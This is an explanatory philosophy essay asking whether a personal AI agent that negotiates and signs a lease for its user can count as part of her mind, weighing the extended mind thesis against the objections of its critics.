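# Can a personal AI agent be part of the person it acts for?

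## Personal AI agents and the claim that minds extend beyond the body

A personal AI agent, or delegate, is an AI system that keeps a lasting record of one person and acts for that person. Writers on AI agents call that person the principal, a term from economics and law. The extended mind thesis, an older claim in philosophy, holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. Its best-known example is a notebook that a man with memory loss carries everywhere and trusts. If a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, an agent that holds years of a person's correspondence seems to be a candidate too, and someone who delegates to it may be extending her own agency rather than giving it away. This matters for ordinary questions, such as whether someone has agreed to the terms of a contract she never read.

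### What personal agents do in late 2026

Personal AI agents are now consumer products. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. OpenAI launched its own, called dots, three weeks later and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. Unlike chatbots, these agents can act for the user. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a chatbot can help word a reply to an email, whereas an agent could in theory receive a coworker's email, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply on its own.

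To act well for a user, an agent has to know them, and the way these products remember users has changed a good deal. ChatGPT once relied on a list of saved notes, which it wrote only during a conversation and usually on a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI found that the notes tended to become outdated. Since April 2025, the system has also curated memories from past chats in the background, which the company calls dreaming. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and can recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

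The agents also have broad access to people's accounts. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Muse can read a user's email and, with permission, send messages. Just before the launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a report that Muse would also track expenses on users' bank accounts. This access lets the agents carry out multi-step tasks. Muse opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates, and keeps working after the user closes the app; Meta's examples include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses such as watching several websites for apartments that match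 the user's budget and preferences.

Personal agents mostly stop to ask the user before doing anything serious. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a dot that spots a price drop starts the refund request only after the user approves. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes a new dot that began with very little access and asked for more as its tasks required. An agent's designers decide how often it stops to ask. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they argue that developers can set it separately from the agent's capability. Their scale has five levels, each named for the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The next levels are collaborator,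 consultant and approver, and at the highest the user is an observer.

### Mara's lease

Suppose Mara has an agent that stores her mail, her calendar and years of their conversations, and can access her bank account. Her lease is about to run out, so she asks the agent to renew it. The agent negotiates with her landlord's AI agent, agrees to a longer term in exchange for lower rent, and signs. Mara did not ask for that trade and may never have thought of it.

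Current products can already do nearly everything in this case except sign the lease. A product like Muse would presumably treat a lease at least as carefully as a purchase and ask first, so suppose that Mara has given her agent permission in advance. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes persistent agents that represent their users and describes four stages of development. Mara's case belongs to the last stage, in which the agent handles both the work and the decisions within some domain, and the user mostly audits afterwards but can revoke the arrangement. Wu, Ma and colleagues place current products earlier, between a stage in which users steer the key decisions and one in which they step in at a few checkpoints. They also expect different people's agents to take over much of the routine scheduling and negotiation between them, as happens here.

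### The Tetris cases and the parity principle

Mara's agent might count as part of her mind under an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. *The Extended Mind* (1998) begins with a person at a computer screen who has to judge whether shapes would fit into sockets. In one version, she rotates each shape in her imagination. In another, she can press a button to rotate the image on the screen. In a third, set in the future, she can use either her imagination or a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does.

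Rotating a shape with the implant seems to Clark and Chalmers clearly on a par with rotating it in the imagination. The button and the computer do the same computational work as the implant, but that work is split between a person and a machine. Anyone who counts the implant's rotation as thinking but not the button's therefore needs a reason other than the button's being outside the skull, because whether thinking stops at the skull is the question in dispute.

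The cases with the imagination and the button describe real options for players of the video game Tetris, who must steer falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers take their figures from a 1994 paper by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world in order to help someone think. A pragmatic action, such as putting cement into a hole in a dam, changes the world because someone wants the change itself.

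Clark and Chalmers draw a rule from this that later writers named the parity principle. Under this rule, a part of the world is part of a person's cognitive process if, while the person is dealing with a task, it functions in a way that "we would have no hesitation in recognizing" as part of that process if it happened in the head.

The rule holds the function of a process fixed and changes only its location. It relies on people's ability to recognize thinking inside a head rather than on a definition of thinking, so it won't persuade a critic who doubts that the implant thinks. The rule also doesn't settle whose thinking a process is. Weighing a longer term against a lower rent would count as thinking whether it happened in Mara's head or her landlord's. In the Tetris case nobody would ask whose thinking it is, because the player presses the button and sees the result within a third of a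 second. Clark and Chalmers appeal here to coupling, a steady two-way causal link between a person and a thing. The player and the computer jointly govern what happens next, and removing the computer would reduce the player's competence, just as losing part of her brain would.

### Otto, Inga and the museum

The Tetris cases concern processing, so a sceptic could accept them and still insist that beliefs and desires are only in the brain. Clark and Chalmers answer with a story about two people in New York. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the belief was in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, which he uses to record new information and look up old information. He also hears of the exhibition, finds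 the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

The notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. Clark and Chalmers therefore argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the ink on paper was part of what made it true that he believed this. They limit the claim by allowing that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the body. They also rest their case on the fact that Otto uses the notebook constantly, reaches it easily and trusts what he finds there, which would not be true of a guidebook he opened once.

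One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark and Chalmers think this explanation is needlessly complicated. Otto consults the notebook in almost everything he does, so the objection would add a belief about the notebook to every explanation of his actions, yet nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. Another objection is that Otto has to read the address, whereas Inga simply recalls it. Clark and Chalmers answer partly that the notebook and Otto's brain form one system, so information passing between them doesn't come from outside. This won't persuade someone who doubts that there is one system. Clark and Chalmers also give a better answer, which is that how a retrieval feels should not decide whether someone has a belief. The Terminator, the robot in the film, still has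 memories even though it sees them displayed in its visual field.

If the argument works for Otto, it applies directly to Mara. Her agent's files contain the date her lease ends. If she depends on those files as Otto depends on his notebook, she believes that the lease ends on that date before she asks the agent, and while she is thinking about something else.

### An older claim about meaning

The claim that minds extend beyond the body is easily confused with an earlier claim by philosophers that what a person thinks depends on her surroundings. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid people call water has a different chemical makeup, which he labelled XYZ. A person on Earth and her double on that planet can match from the skin inwards and still mean different things by "water", because each learned the word from samples of a different liquid. Tyler Burge extended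 this idea in 1979.

The surroundings that matter in Putnam's story lie at the far end of a long causal history and make no difference to what the two women physically do. Clark and Chalmers call this passive externalism. They call their own view active externalism, because it concerns surroundings that directly affect present behaviour. In their example, Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but he once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there while Otto walks to 53rd. Active externalism might give us a reason to count Mara's agent as part of her mind, but Putnam's point does not, because the history of a word fixes part of what she means by it whether or not she has an agent.

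### Mind, agency and self

One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* is "Dots are an extension of you". Taken literally, this could mean any of three claims that philosophers discuss: that the agent is part of Mara's mind (extended mind), part of what acts when she acts (extended agency), or part of Mara herself (extended self). People often confuse these claims, but the lease example shows that each could be true without the others.

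Suppose Mara relies on the agent's files as Otto relies on his notebook, but negotiates the renewal with her landlord and signs it herself. Her belief about the end date lies partly outside her body, yet the agent has not negotiated or signed anything. Someone who counts everything a person uses to decide as part of what acts will object that the files are already part of the action. On that broad reading, mind and agency are harder to separate.

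Mara could instead use a new agent that has no record of her. She works out the lease terms herself and tells the agent to accept exactly those, and it sends the offer and signs. A prosthetic hand may well be part of what signs when its wearer signs, though nobody would expect it to contain the wearer's beliefs. Similarly, this agent could be part of what acts when Mara renews her lease while contributing nothing to what she believes.

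A claim about Mara herself is about what she is, so it affects whether someone who wiped the agent's files would injure her or only destroy her property. If the end date of the lease vanished from the files, she would still be the same Mara, as people are when they forget a date. One can therefore hold that a belief of hers is outside her body and still deny that she extends that far, although Clark and Chalmers say, in a single paragraph near the end of their paper, that an extended self does seem to follow. One could also accept only the claim about the self. If Mara withdrew every permission and stopped consulting the agent, the years of conversation would sit on a server and no longer guide any thought or action, but she might still regard them as part of who she is, as some people regard their letters.

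### The agent as tool or representative

Most people would describe the lease more simply, with the agent as a tool or something like a hired representative, and not as part of Mara. "Tool" fits Otto's notebook better than it fits her agent, because a notebook does not choose the terms of a contract. A representative can choose them within limits that the principal sets.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, applies this picture to AI. A delegated agent acts under a mandate, an authorization that defines what it may do for its principal and that the principal can revoke. When the mandate is ongoing and the agent stays continuously coupled to the principal's situation, Ferreira calls the arrangement symbiotic and intends it to augment the principal's judgment, not replace it. The agent and the principal are still two parties, and the agent is answerable to the principal.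 The company that runs the agent may be a third party, since it can shut the agent down no matter who holds the mandate. The company's power does not by itself refute extension, because a company could have the same power over a neural implant, and Clark and Chalmers count the implant's work as thinking.

Closeness alone does not decide between the two descriptions, and some writers use both. Wu and colleagues describe their proposed agent both as a system that externalizes the user's cognition and as a digital representative of the user. If the agent is Mara's representative, the longer term in the trade can bind her because she authorized the agent to agree to one, much as if she had sent a human negotiator, but she never decided on a longer term herself. Calling the agent part of what acts when she acts makes the stronger claim that Mara herself accepted the longer term.

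## Access, trust and endorsement as conditions on the agent

On Clark and Chalmers's view, only some of what a person can look up is part of her mind. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, reports Clark's remark that a theory would be worth little if it implied that he knew everything in an encyclopaedia he had bought and kept in his garage. Otto's notebook must have features that the encyclopaedia lacks, and Mara's agent needs those features too if its files are to count as her memory.

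### The four features of Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that make it natural to credit him with a belief. He rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it. He can easily get the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically once he finds it. He also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. Endorsing something here means accepting it as true (epistemic endorsement). This differs from standing behind a motive or an act as one's own (practical endorsement), because Mara could accept that her agent agreed to a longer lease and still disown the deal.

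Clark and Chalmers doubted that a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief. People may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously endorsing them. The requirement also makes belief depend partly on history. Anyone who wants only the present to matter can drop it and read constant use as a claim about what Otto would do, not what he has always done. Clark's later conditions, which philosophers call "trust and glue", leave out past endorsement. They require that the resource be reliably available and typically used, that its information be easy to reach, and that the person endorse that information more or less automatically. Clark adds that she should not usually scrutinize it as she would another person's opinion.

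The features come in degrees. The fewer of them a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and Clark and Chalmers allow that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer. If the owner of a Filofax, a personal organizer, sometimes says "I don't know" without opening it, its contents count less clearly as her beliefs. In 1998 they expected that the Internet would not meet the conditions for most people, though they thought certain files on a person's own computer might.

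### How Mara's agent does on each feature

Mara's agent can repeat something from her files, such as the date her lease ends, which she told it last year. It can also work out something new for her, such as a fair rent for a longer term.

| Feature | The end date Mara gave the agent | A fair rent the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Passes while the service lasts | Passes in part: an update can change the answers |
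| Easy access | Passes | Passes in part: no answer exists until she asks |
| Automatic acceptance | Passes if she relies on it without checking | Passes in part: she can accept it unchecked, but probably shouldn't |
| Past conscious endorsement | Passes | Fails |

Access is the easiest condition to meet. Clark and Chalmers ask only that the information be within easy reach in most situations where it matters, and Mara can get the date from her phone in a few seconds. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep either. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a woman called Lucy, whose memory has only a weak link to the rest of her brain, and still credit her with believing that the museum is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle for the address and often failed.

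Otto's entries go wherever his notebook goes, but Mara's phone may be no use for reaching files on a server when it has no connection. Smart concludes that the information has to be available, and that the device matters only as one way of getting to it. Distance alone does not rule out counting Mara's files as part of her memory, even if they are in a data centre on another continent. Smart adapts a thought experiment of Daniel Dennett's in which someone's hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, sits in a jar on the other side of the planet and exchanges signals with the rest of her brain over the Internet. If it went on doing its job, most people would presumably still count it as part of her mind.

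### Answers that did not exist before

Suppose Mara asks what rent would be fair for a two-year lease, and the agent composes an answer from her budget, local listings and the landlord's old emails. She can't have endorsed the answer earlier, because it didn't exist yet. The doubts about requiring past endorsement seem to let the answer count as her belief anyway, since people may have beliefs they never consciously endorsed.

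This helps with some of what an agent stores. An agent that curates memories in the background, as ChatGPT does, might note that Mara hates moving house, although she never said so and has never seen the note. The note is rather like a belief she picked up subliminally. It exists before anyone consults it, and it can guide what happens next.

It doesn't help with the fair rent. Otto could have his belief before he looked only because the entry was already in the notebook. Until Mara asks, there is no entry about the fair rent that could count as her earlier belief. Her case is more like arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 17 by 23 comes to believe that the answer is 391 by working it out, and did not believe it before. If the agent's working-out belongs to Mara at all, it belongs to her as a process, like the rotation of a Tetris shape by a player, and not as a stored belief.

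Smart gives an example that fits this reading. A person walking in a forest holds a leaf up to her headset's camera, an app identifies the tree as a hornbeam, and the name appears in her field of view. Smart asks why we should deny that she is an expert on trees if this process guides her in roughly the way memory would. It is easier to credit her with an ability to identify trees than to say she already believed the tree was a hornbeam before she raised the leaf.

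### When the provider changes the model

Even the stored date depends on Mara's provider, which can overnight replace the model behind her agent, change how the agent stores information, or close the service.

Clark and Chalmers grant that someone might take Otto's notebook, but they point out that a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain. In their view, the mere possibility of loss doesn't deprive Otto or Inga of a belief in the meantime. They also imagine a module plugged into the brain to add short-term memory, and they hold that its work is fully cognitive while it is plugged in. By the same reasoning, if the provider closed the service tomorrow, Mara would lose part of her memory, but it wouldn't follow that the files had never been part of it.

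The comparison with the surgeon is weaker than it looks, because Inga will probably never meet such a surgeon, whereas companies routinely change their products. An unannounced update is also a harder case than a closure. If the service closed, Mara would notice and make other arrangements. After an update, she finds the agent under the same name in the same place and keeps trusting it because it served her well before. She still has access and still accepts what it tells her, but the answers now come from a different system.

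How much this matters depends on what has changed. If the new model reads the same files and reports the same date, Mara has lost nothing important, just as Otto would lose nothing important by copying his notes into a new notebook. But if the new model weighs rent against length of lease differently, the agent might recommend a trade on Tuesday that it would have advised against on Monday, even though Mara has learned and reconsidered nothing in between. Anyone who counts the weighing as hers has to say that her judgment changed overnight.

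That isn't absurd in itself, since what Twin Otto believes also depends on his notebook. But Twin Otto wrote the wrong street there himself. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had planted, and they decline to give a categorical answer. The files therefore have a much better claim than the model to be part of Mara's mind, as far as constancy goes. A provider could strengthen the model's claim by announcing changes in advance and letting people keep an older version.

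### Automatic acceptance

Automatic acceptance makes the notebook work like memory, but it also means that the person will believe a wrong entry. Clark used the automatic acceptance condition to exclude Google. He argued that people evaluate what they find there, so Google doesn't qualify even when it is constantly at hand on a phone. Smart replies that this is a claim about how people behave, and that nobody should assume without evidence that people are so careful.

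Language models make the problem more serious. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not accept their output automatically, and that doing so is the main way in which teams of humans and AI go wrong. Strictly, then, a language model that someone uses well fails the classical conditions, because she consults it rather than simply relying on it. Oddly, this means the agent becomes part of Mara's mind only if she is careless and doesn't check its work.

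*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* therefore prefers the idea of an AI extender, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed in 2019. An extender is an AI device that does part of a person's thinking and is not autonomous apart from her. She doesn't have to accept its output automatically for it to count as an extender, but it carries risks that a notebook does not. Her own ability may weaken, she may become dependent on the device, and someone may manipulate her through it.

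A less drastic answer comes from a dispute about ordinary memory. Michaelian objected that people don't automatically endorse what they remember either. The brain partly reconstructs memories, and further processes assess what it retrieves before the person accepts or rejects it. If extended memory had to skip that assessment, it would not be much like ordinary memory. Clark replied that what Otto reads in his notebook goes through the same automatic checks as what he recalls, and that the endorsement condition means only that he need not deliberately examine the notebook.

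On this reading, Mara can meet the condition without being gullible. If the agent told her that her lease ended in 1926, she would automatically doubt it, as she would doubt a memory of eating breakfast on the Moon. But a wrong month wouldn't seem strange, and the agent's sentence could look the same whether the date came from the contract or from an email it had misread. Automatic checks also wouldn't help much with errors that arise because the agent searches for a good deal by a measure that isn't hers. We would need experiments to find out how well people's automatic checks work on text written by a machine. Mara could also accept dates without thinking but still read every proposed clause of a lease, in which case the condition would hold only for the dates.

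### Degrees of integration

If the conditions hold for only some of the information, perhaps we shouldn't expect a yes or no for the agent as a whole. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, describes eight dimensions of integration between a person and an artifact instead of setting a strict test: the flow of information between them, how reliably she can reach it, how lasting the relationship is, how much she trusts it, how easily she uses it, how easily she understands the information, how much it is tailored to her, and how much using it transforms her own abilities. Higher scores mean closer integration, but there is no exact point at which an artifact that supports her becomes part of her.

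Information flow is the most informative dimension for Mara's case. Information flows one way from a map to its reader, and both ways when someone writes a shopping list and reads it later in the shop. The flow is reciprocal when someone writes an academic paper, because a rough outline suggests details, the details force a change to the outline, and each step depends on the one before. Mara gets her end date back from the agent as she gave it, as she would from a list. If she and the agent drafted an offer to the landlord together, each reworking what the other had written, they would be much more closely integrated. But when the agent bargains with the landlord's agent, the two machines settle the terms without Mara, so the most consequential part of the renewal scores lowest on this dimension.

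Heersmink also separates explicit trust, which follows a conscious evaluation, from implicit trust, which does not. People trust their own notes implicitly, partly because they assume that nobody else has altered them. He describes an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a smartphone while a child at home uses the desktop computer to add things he wants. A parent who didn't notice the change would trust the list as much as before, so a high score for trust is evidence of close integration but not of safety.

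### Tools that go unnoticed and tools that people understand

Some philosophers have thought a tool becomes part of the mind only if its user stops noticing it. The idea goes back to Martin Heidegger, who observed that a skilled carpenter attends to the work and not to the hammer, and to Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who made a similar point about a blind person's cane. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, calls such a tool transparent. He sets aside another common use of the word, in which a device is transparent if people understand how it works. A device can be transparent in either sense without being transparent in the other. A broken device, for example, may be easy to understand but impossible to ignore, while people could easily use an AI agent without noticing it or having any idea what happens inside.

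Wheeler thinks this combination is dangerous. He cites work by Szegedy and colleagues on a neural network trained to recognize pictures of cars. They changed some of the pictures so slightly that people could see no difference, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Engineers can add such pictures to the training data, but similar errors may appear elsewhere. Wheeler worries that these networks classify things differently from the people who use them. He imagines one in a wearable assistant that classifies situations for its user so smoothly that she doesn't notice it. If the extended mind thesis is true, the assistant's classifications may be on the way to counting as her unconscious beliefs, and other people may judge her for them. Suppose Mara's agent rated landlords as unreliable because of their surnames, and she didn't notice. Mara would then presumably be prejudiced, even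 if she had never consciously had a prejudiced thought.

Wheeler would rather have smart tools that catch people's attention without interrupting them, as road signs and the spoken directions of a map app do. He accepts that if only unnoticed tools can be part of the mind, designers who follow his advice are choosing embedded cognition, in which outside things support thinking without being part of it.

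The agent may not have to go unnoticed to be part of Mara's mind, however. Wheeler explores the requirement without defending it, and he notes that biofeedback devices can make people aware of their own brain activity, yet nobody thinks their brains then stop being part of their minds. He suggests that these people still experience the world through the processes they are observing. In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject the requirement and deny that facts about experience can settle whether something is part of the mind or merely affects it. In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada questions how theorists have described transparent tools. Other philosophers still defend the requirement, but in a form that lets a person notice a thing and use it transparently at the same time. On any of these views, if Mara notices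 the agent when it asks for her approval, that alone doesn't stop it from being part of her mind.

### Inspecting the agent and re-evaluating it

Noticing the agent is not much use to Mara if she can't act on what she notices. Robert Clowes proposes a condition he calls epistemic possession, which requires that a person be able, at least minimally, to inspect, police and revise a resource. He wants a stricter test because, as he argues in *Epistemic Agency and the Extended Mind*, smartphones meet the original conditions so easily that they threaten to make the theory absurd. Kim Sterelny's condition is that the person has tailored the resource to herself and adapted her own mental habits to it, but Clowes doubts that adding this would be enough.

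Clowes (2020) points out in *The Internet Extended Person* that online services are personalized to their users through extensive profiling, although the users have not necessarily customized them. Mara can correct the end date of her lease in her agent's files, and a well-made product would let her read and delete the notes it keeps on her. She can't inspect the model to find out why it put a lower rent ahead of the freedom to move, or change that priority inside the model. Her files could therefore meet Clowes's condition, but the model mostly doesn't.

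The demand need only be that a person can examine a resource when she has reason to, not that she does so every time she uses it. This addresses a worry of Clark's, mentioned in an abstract from ArgLab, a philosophy group in Lisbon, that the kind of epistemic agency some philosophers demand would require equipment that is not transparent. Inga can't inspect the brain cells that store the museum's address, but she can stop and wonder whether she has mixed up two museums, try to remember her last visit, and change her mind. Mara can do something similar if the agent shows her the contract from which it took the date. Asking the agent to explain its preference for lower rent is a poorer check, because the explanation comes from the same model as the preference.

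Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes a further criterion designed with AI in mind. A person must keep judging whether the AI is reliable, trustworthy and accessible for as long as she uses it, and must remove it if it fails. Oliveira thinks Clark and Chalmers assumed something like this without stating it, since a single check at the start wouldn't show whether the AI was reliable later. The criterion is well suited to cases where the provider updates the model. Mara's experience with last month's model is weak evidence about this month's, so she ought to test it again, but she will only know to do this if the provider tells her about the change.

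If Oliveira means that Mara should judge the agent every time she uses it, nothing could satisfy both maintainability and automatic acceptance. Reading through a month of its decisions now and then would avoid this conflict, but not the deeper problem that the agent may influence her judgment. Oliveira cites research suggesting that automated recommendations can change people's taste in music. If Mara's agent can likewise change what she wants from a home, she may end up judging it by standards it gave her. Oliveira also requires an off switch, but that won't help someone who no longer sees any reason to use it. Partly for such reasons, Oliveira advises against coupling our minds with AI until we understand it better.

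### Clark on generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognizing this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, people never had a purely biological way of thinking to protect, and the useful question is which resources they should take in and on what terms.

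His answer requires some work from users. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of extended cognitive hygiene, the critical practices that people need if the thinking they hand over is to improve their own thinking rather than degrade it. They should be as discerning about what they let AI do for them as about what they let into their biological minds. In its examples, a researcher keeps her judgment if she uses AI only to find a reference or convert a unit. She hands over more if it summarizes papers that she would otherwise have read and compared herself, and much more if it decides which questions matter and what to conclude. Mara is looking up a reference when she asks for the end date of her lease, but she is letting the agent decide what matters if she leaves it to judge whether lower rent is worth a longer term.

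Such discernment is compatible with automatic acceptance if it comes before the use, or between uses. In a 2018 essay with Carter and Palermos, Clark wrote that tools which extend the mind should bypass slow, deliberate attention. People choose a dictionary with some care and then look words up in it without questioning its accuracy. Clark has not given up on extension in the case of language models either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that he argued in 2025, with Smart and Clowes, that the design and use of models which look up stored documents before answering converge with the extended mind thesis. Mara's agent works this way when it searches her files before replying to her.

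### Whether the trust must be warranted

Clowes, Oliveira and Clark all want people's trust in AI to be deserved. But Otto simply trusted his notebook, and that seems to be enough for belief. Twin Otto trusts a notebook with the wrong street in it, and Clark and Chalmers say that he still has a belief, though a false one. People with bad memories still believe what they seem to remember. It would be strange to hold the agent to a higher standard than the brain, because the argument began from the idea that location shouldn't matter.

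Knowing something takes more than believing it, but it doesn't necessarily take more reflection. A review of the essay collection *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Duncan Pritchard's view that people can know things through a device once they have integrated it into their cognitive character. A child wearing night-vision glasses could learn what is in front of her without ever having thought about how far to trust them. If so, Mara could know when her lease ends without auditing anything, provided that using the agent exercises her own cognitive ability. Her feeling that she knows wouldn't show that she does. ArgLab's abstract cites psychological work by Ward in which many people counted knowledge on the Internet as their own even when they couldn't get online.

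If warrant isn't a condition of membership, the most gullible user has the most extended mind. That is uncomfortable, but we already accept something like it about ordinary minds, since we don't usually say that a belief isn't someone's own because she was tricked into it. Clowes's and Oliveira's conditions therefore seem to me more like advice to Mara about whether to rely on the agent than a test of whether it is already part of her mind. Suppose the agent misreads an email and records that her lease ends in June when it ends in May. If she relies on its files as Otto relies on his notebook, she believes that the lease ends in June, and she may well miss the deadline.

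## Depending on an agent and having it as a part

A patient with a chronic illness may be helpless without her doctor, but nobody thinks the doctor is part of the patient. Mara might be equally helpless if the provider shut down her agent. She might miss bills, lose track of her correspondence and not know what her landlord had last offered. She might well say that she had lost part of her mind, and Clark and Chalmers reasoned in a similar way about the Tetris player and her computer. But her dependence on the agent would not be enough to show that it was part of her.

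*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o affected an estimated 800,000 users and provoked a public backlash. Users said that something in the interaction had mattered to them. But people also grieve for friends and jobs, so we can't tell from the users' distress whether the model had been part of them.

### From "coupled to" to "part of"

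In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that most defences of the extended mind confuse being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They mock the confusion by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and suggest that Clark would have to answer that the pencil was coupled to a mathematician.

Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it often and trusts it, so he and the notebook are coupled. The argument Adams and Aizawa attack concludes from this that the notebook is part of his memory. This conclusion needs a further premise, that anything coupled to a thinker in this way is part of her thinking, and Adams and Aizawa think this premise is false. The nerve cells leading to a muscle are coupled to it, because they release a chemical that makes it contract, but the cells are not part of the muscle and the release of the chemical is not part of the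 contraction. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "coupled to" to "part of" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

The premise still fails if dependence is added to it, because one thing can depend on another without having it as a part. The muscle depends so heavily on the nerve that cutting the nerve would paralyse it, yet the nerve isn't part of the muscle. Likewise, Mara's helplessness without her agent shows how much she relied on it, but not whether it was part of her.

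Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, replies that the objection confuses the extended mind thesis with the argument for it. He and Clark argued from the parity principle and never assumed that coupling was enough. Clark answers the joke with one of his own in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, in which a neuron in V4, a visual area of a monkey's brain, thinks there is a spiral in front of it because it is coupled to the monkey. A single neuron doesn't think anything, but it is part of an animal that does, and a pencil or a notebook could be part of a thinker in the same way. For Clark, the right kind of coupling determines whether a thing belongs to a thinking system. He adds that even if we knew which kinds of thing were fit to be parts of a mind, we would still need to know whose mind a particular one belonged to, and that it's hard to see what could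 determine that except some sort of coupling.

This is a good answer about pencils, but it helps less with Mara's agent, which, unlike a neuron, may do something we would call thinking on its own. The parity principle doesn't show whose thinking that is, so we have only the coupling to decide by. Mara's agent is also coupled to the landlord's, though. After a single instruction from her, the two agents may exchange dozens of messages, each depending on the one before. Clark and Chalmers can reply that the landlord's side lacks the trust and easy access that Otto has with his notebook, but the patient may have both with her doctor.

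### Content that nobody assigned

Adams and Aizawa argue that if coupling doesn't make a thing part of someone's thinking, the nature of the thing itself must. They say we therefore need a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that separates thinking from everything else. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of such a mark, but they propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content.

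The content of a word or a thought is what it is about. The word "dog" is about dogs only because English speakers use it that way, so its content derives from a convention, while a thought about a dog needs no convention. Adams and Aizawa allow that some elements of a thought may have no content of their own, as punctuation marks have none, but they hold that thinking must involve some non-derived content. Otto's notebook fails this test because it contains only English sentences, whose content is derived. The rotation on the Tetris screen also fails, because the images there are the blocks themselves, not representations of them.

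In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark argues that not every part of a cognitive process needs non-derived content. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages that they can recall and read later. The pictures contain only words with conventional meanings, yet most of us would count them as part of the Martians' memory. When Otto reads his notebook, his brain has plenty of non-derived content, so the process as a whole has some, and Clark thinks no one could reasonably require more.

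A language model is a harder case than a notebook. The sentences it produces get their meaning from convention, as the sentences in Otto's notebook do, but the patterns of numbers inside the model do not. Engineers didn't choose which pattern would stand for rent. The patterns formed during training, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what they correspond to. Adams and Aizawa cite a similar fact about the brain as a reason to think that its content isn't conventional. People can't agree on what the firing of a group of neurons will mean in the way they can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender.

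A model learns from text that people wrote, but that may not mean its content is borrowed from them. An argument Adams and Aizawa made about mental images supports this. Clark had suggested that when someone pictures the overlapping circles of a logic diagram, the image gets its meaning from a convention. They replied that people might never have had such images without the convention, but that this is only a fact about history. Nobody would have had mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, and it doesn't follow that those images get their meaning from a convention. A model's dependence on human writers could be historical in the same way. Showing that the model's patterns are about anything would still take a positive theory of content, and philosophers don't agree on one even for brains. If content requires the right causal contact with things in the world, a model that had only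 read about landlords might not have thoughts about them.

Adams and Aizawa also require the right kind of causal process, and they think that brains process information differently from consumer electronics. Their evidence is that brains can handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and mobile phones can't. Software now does all of these things, though perhaps not in the way a brain does, so these examples no longer show a difference. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) allowed that thinking could cross the boundary of the body, but said that nobody had made the case that it currently does.

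Even if a model met both requirements, that would show only that it thinks, not that its thinking is part of the mind of the person it acts for. A doctor's brain is full of non-derived content, but that doesn't make her thoughts part of her patients' minds.

### The embedded alternative

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, the view that outside things support thinking without being part of it. Rupert gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend when the two are alone in a room. The man can find his friend by looking for the only other living thing there, instead of comparing everything in the room with a detailed memory of his friend. This saves him a good deal of mental work, and we can explain how without treating the room as part of his mind.

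Rupert's main argument is that if the embedded view explains as much as the extended view, we should prefer it, because it requires us to revise less of what we already believe. Clark and Chalmers had objected that splitting Otto's walk into looking up the address and acting on it is needlessly complicated, but Rupert replies that the extra steps are informative.

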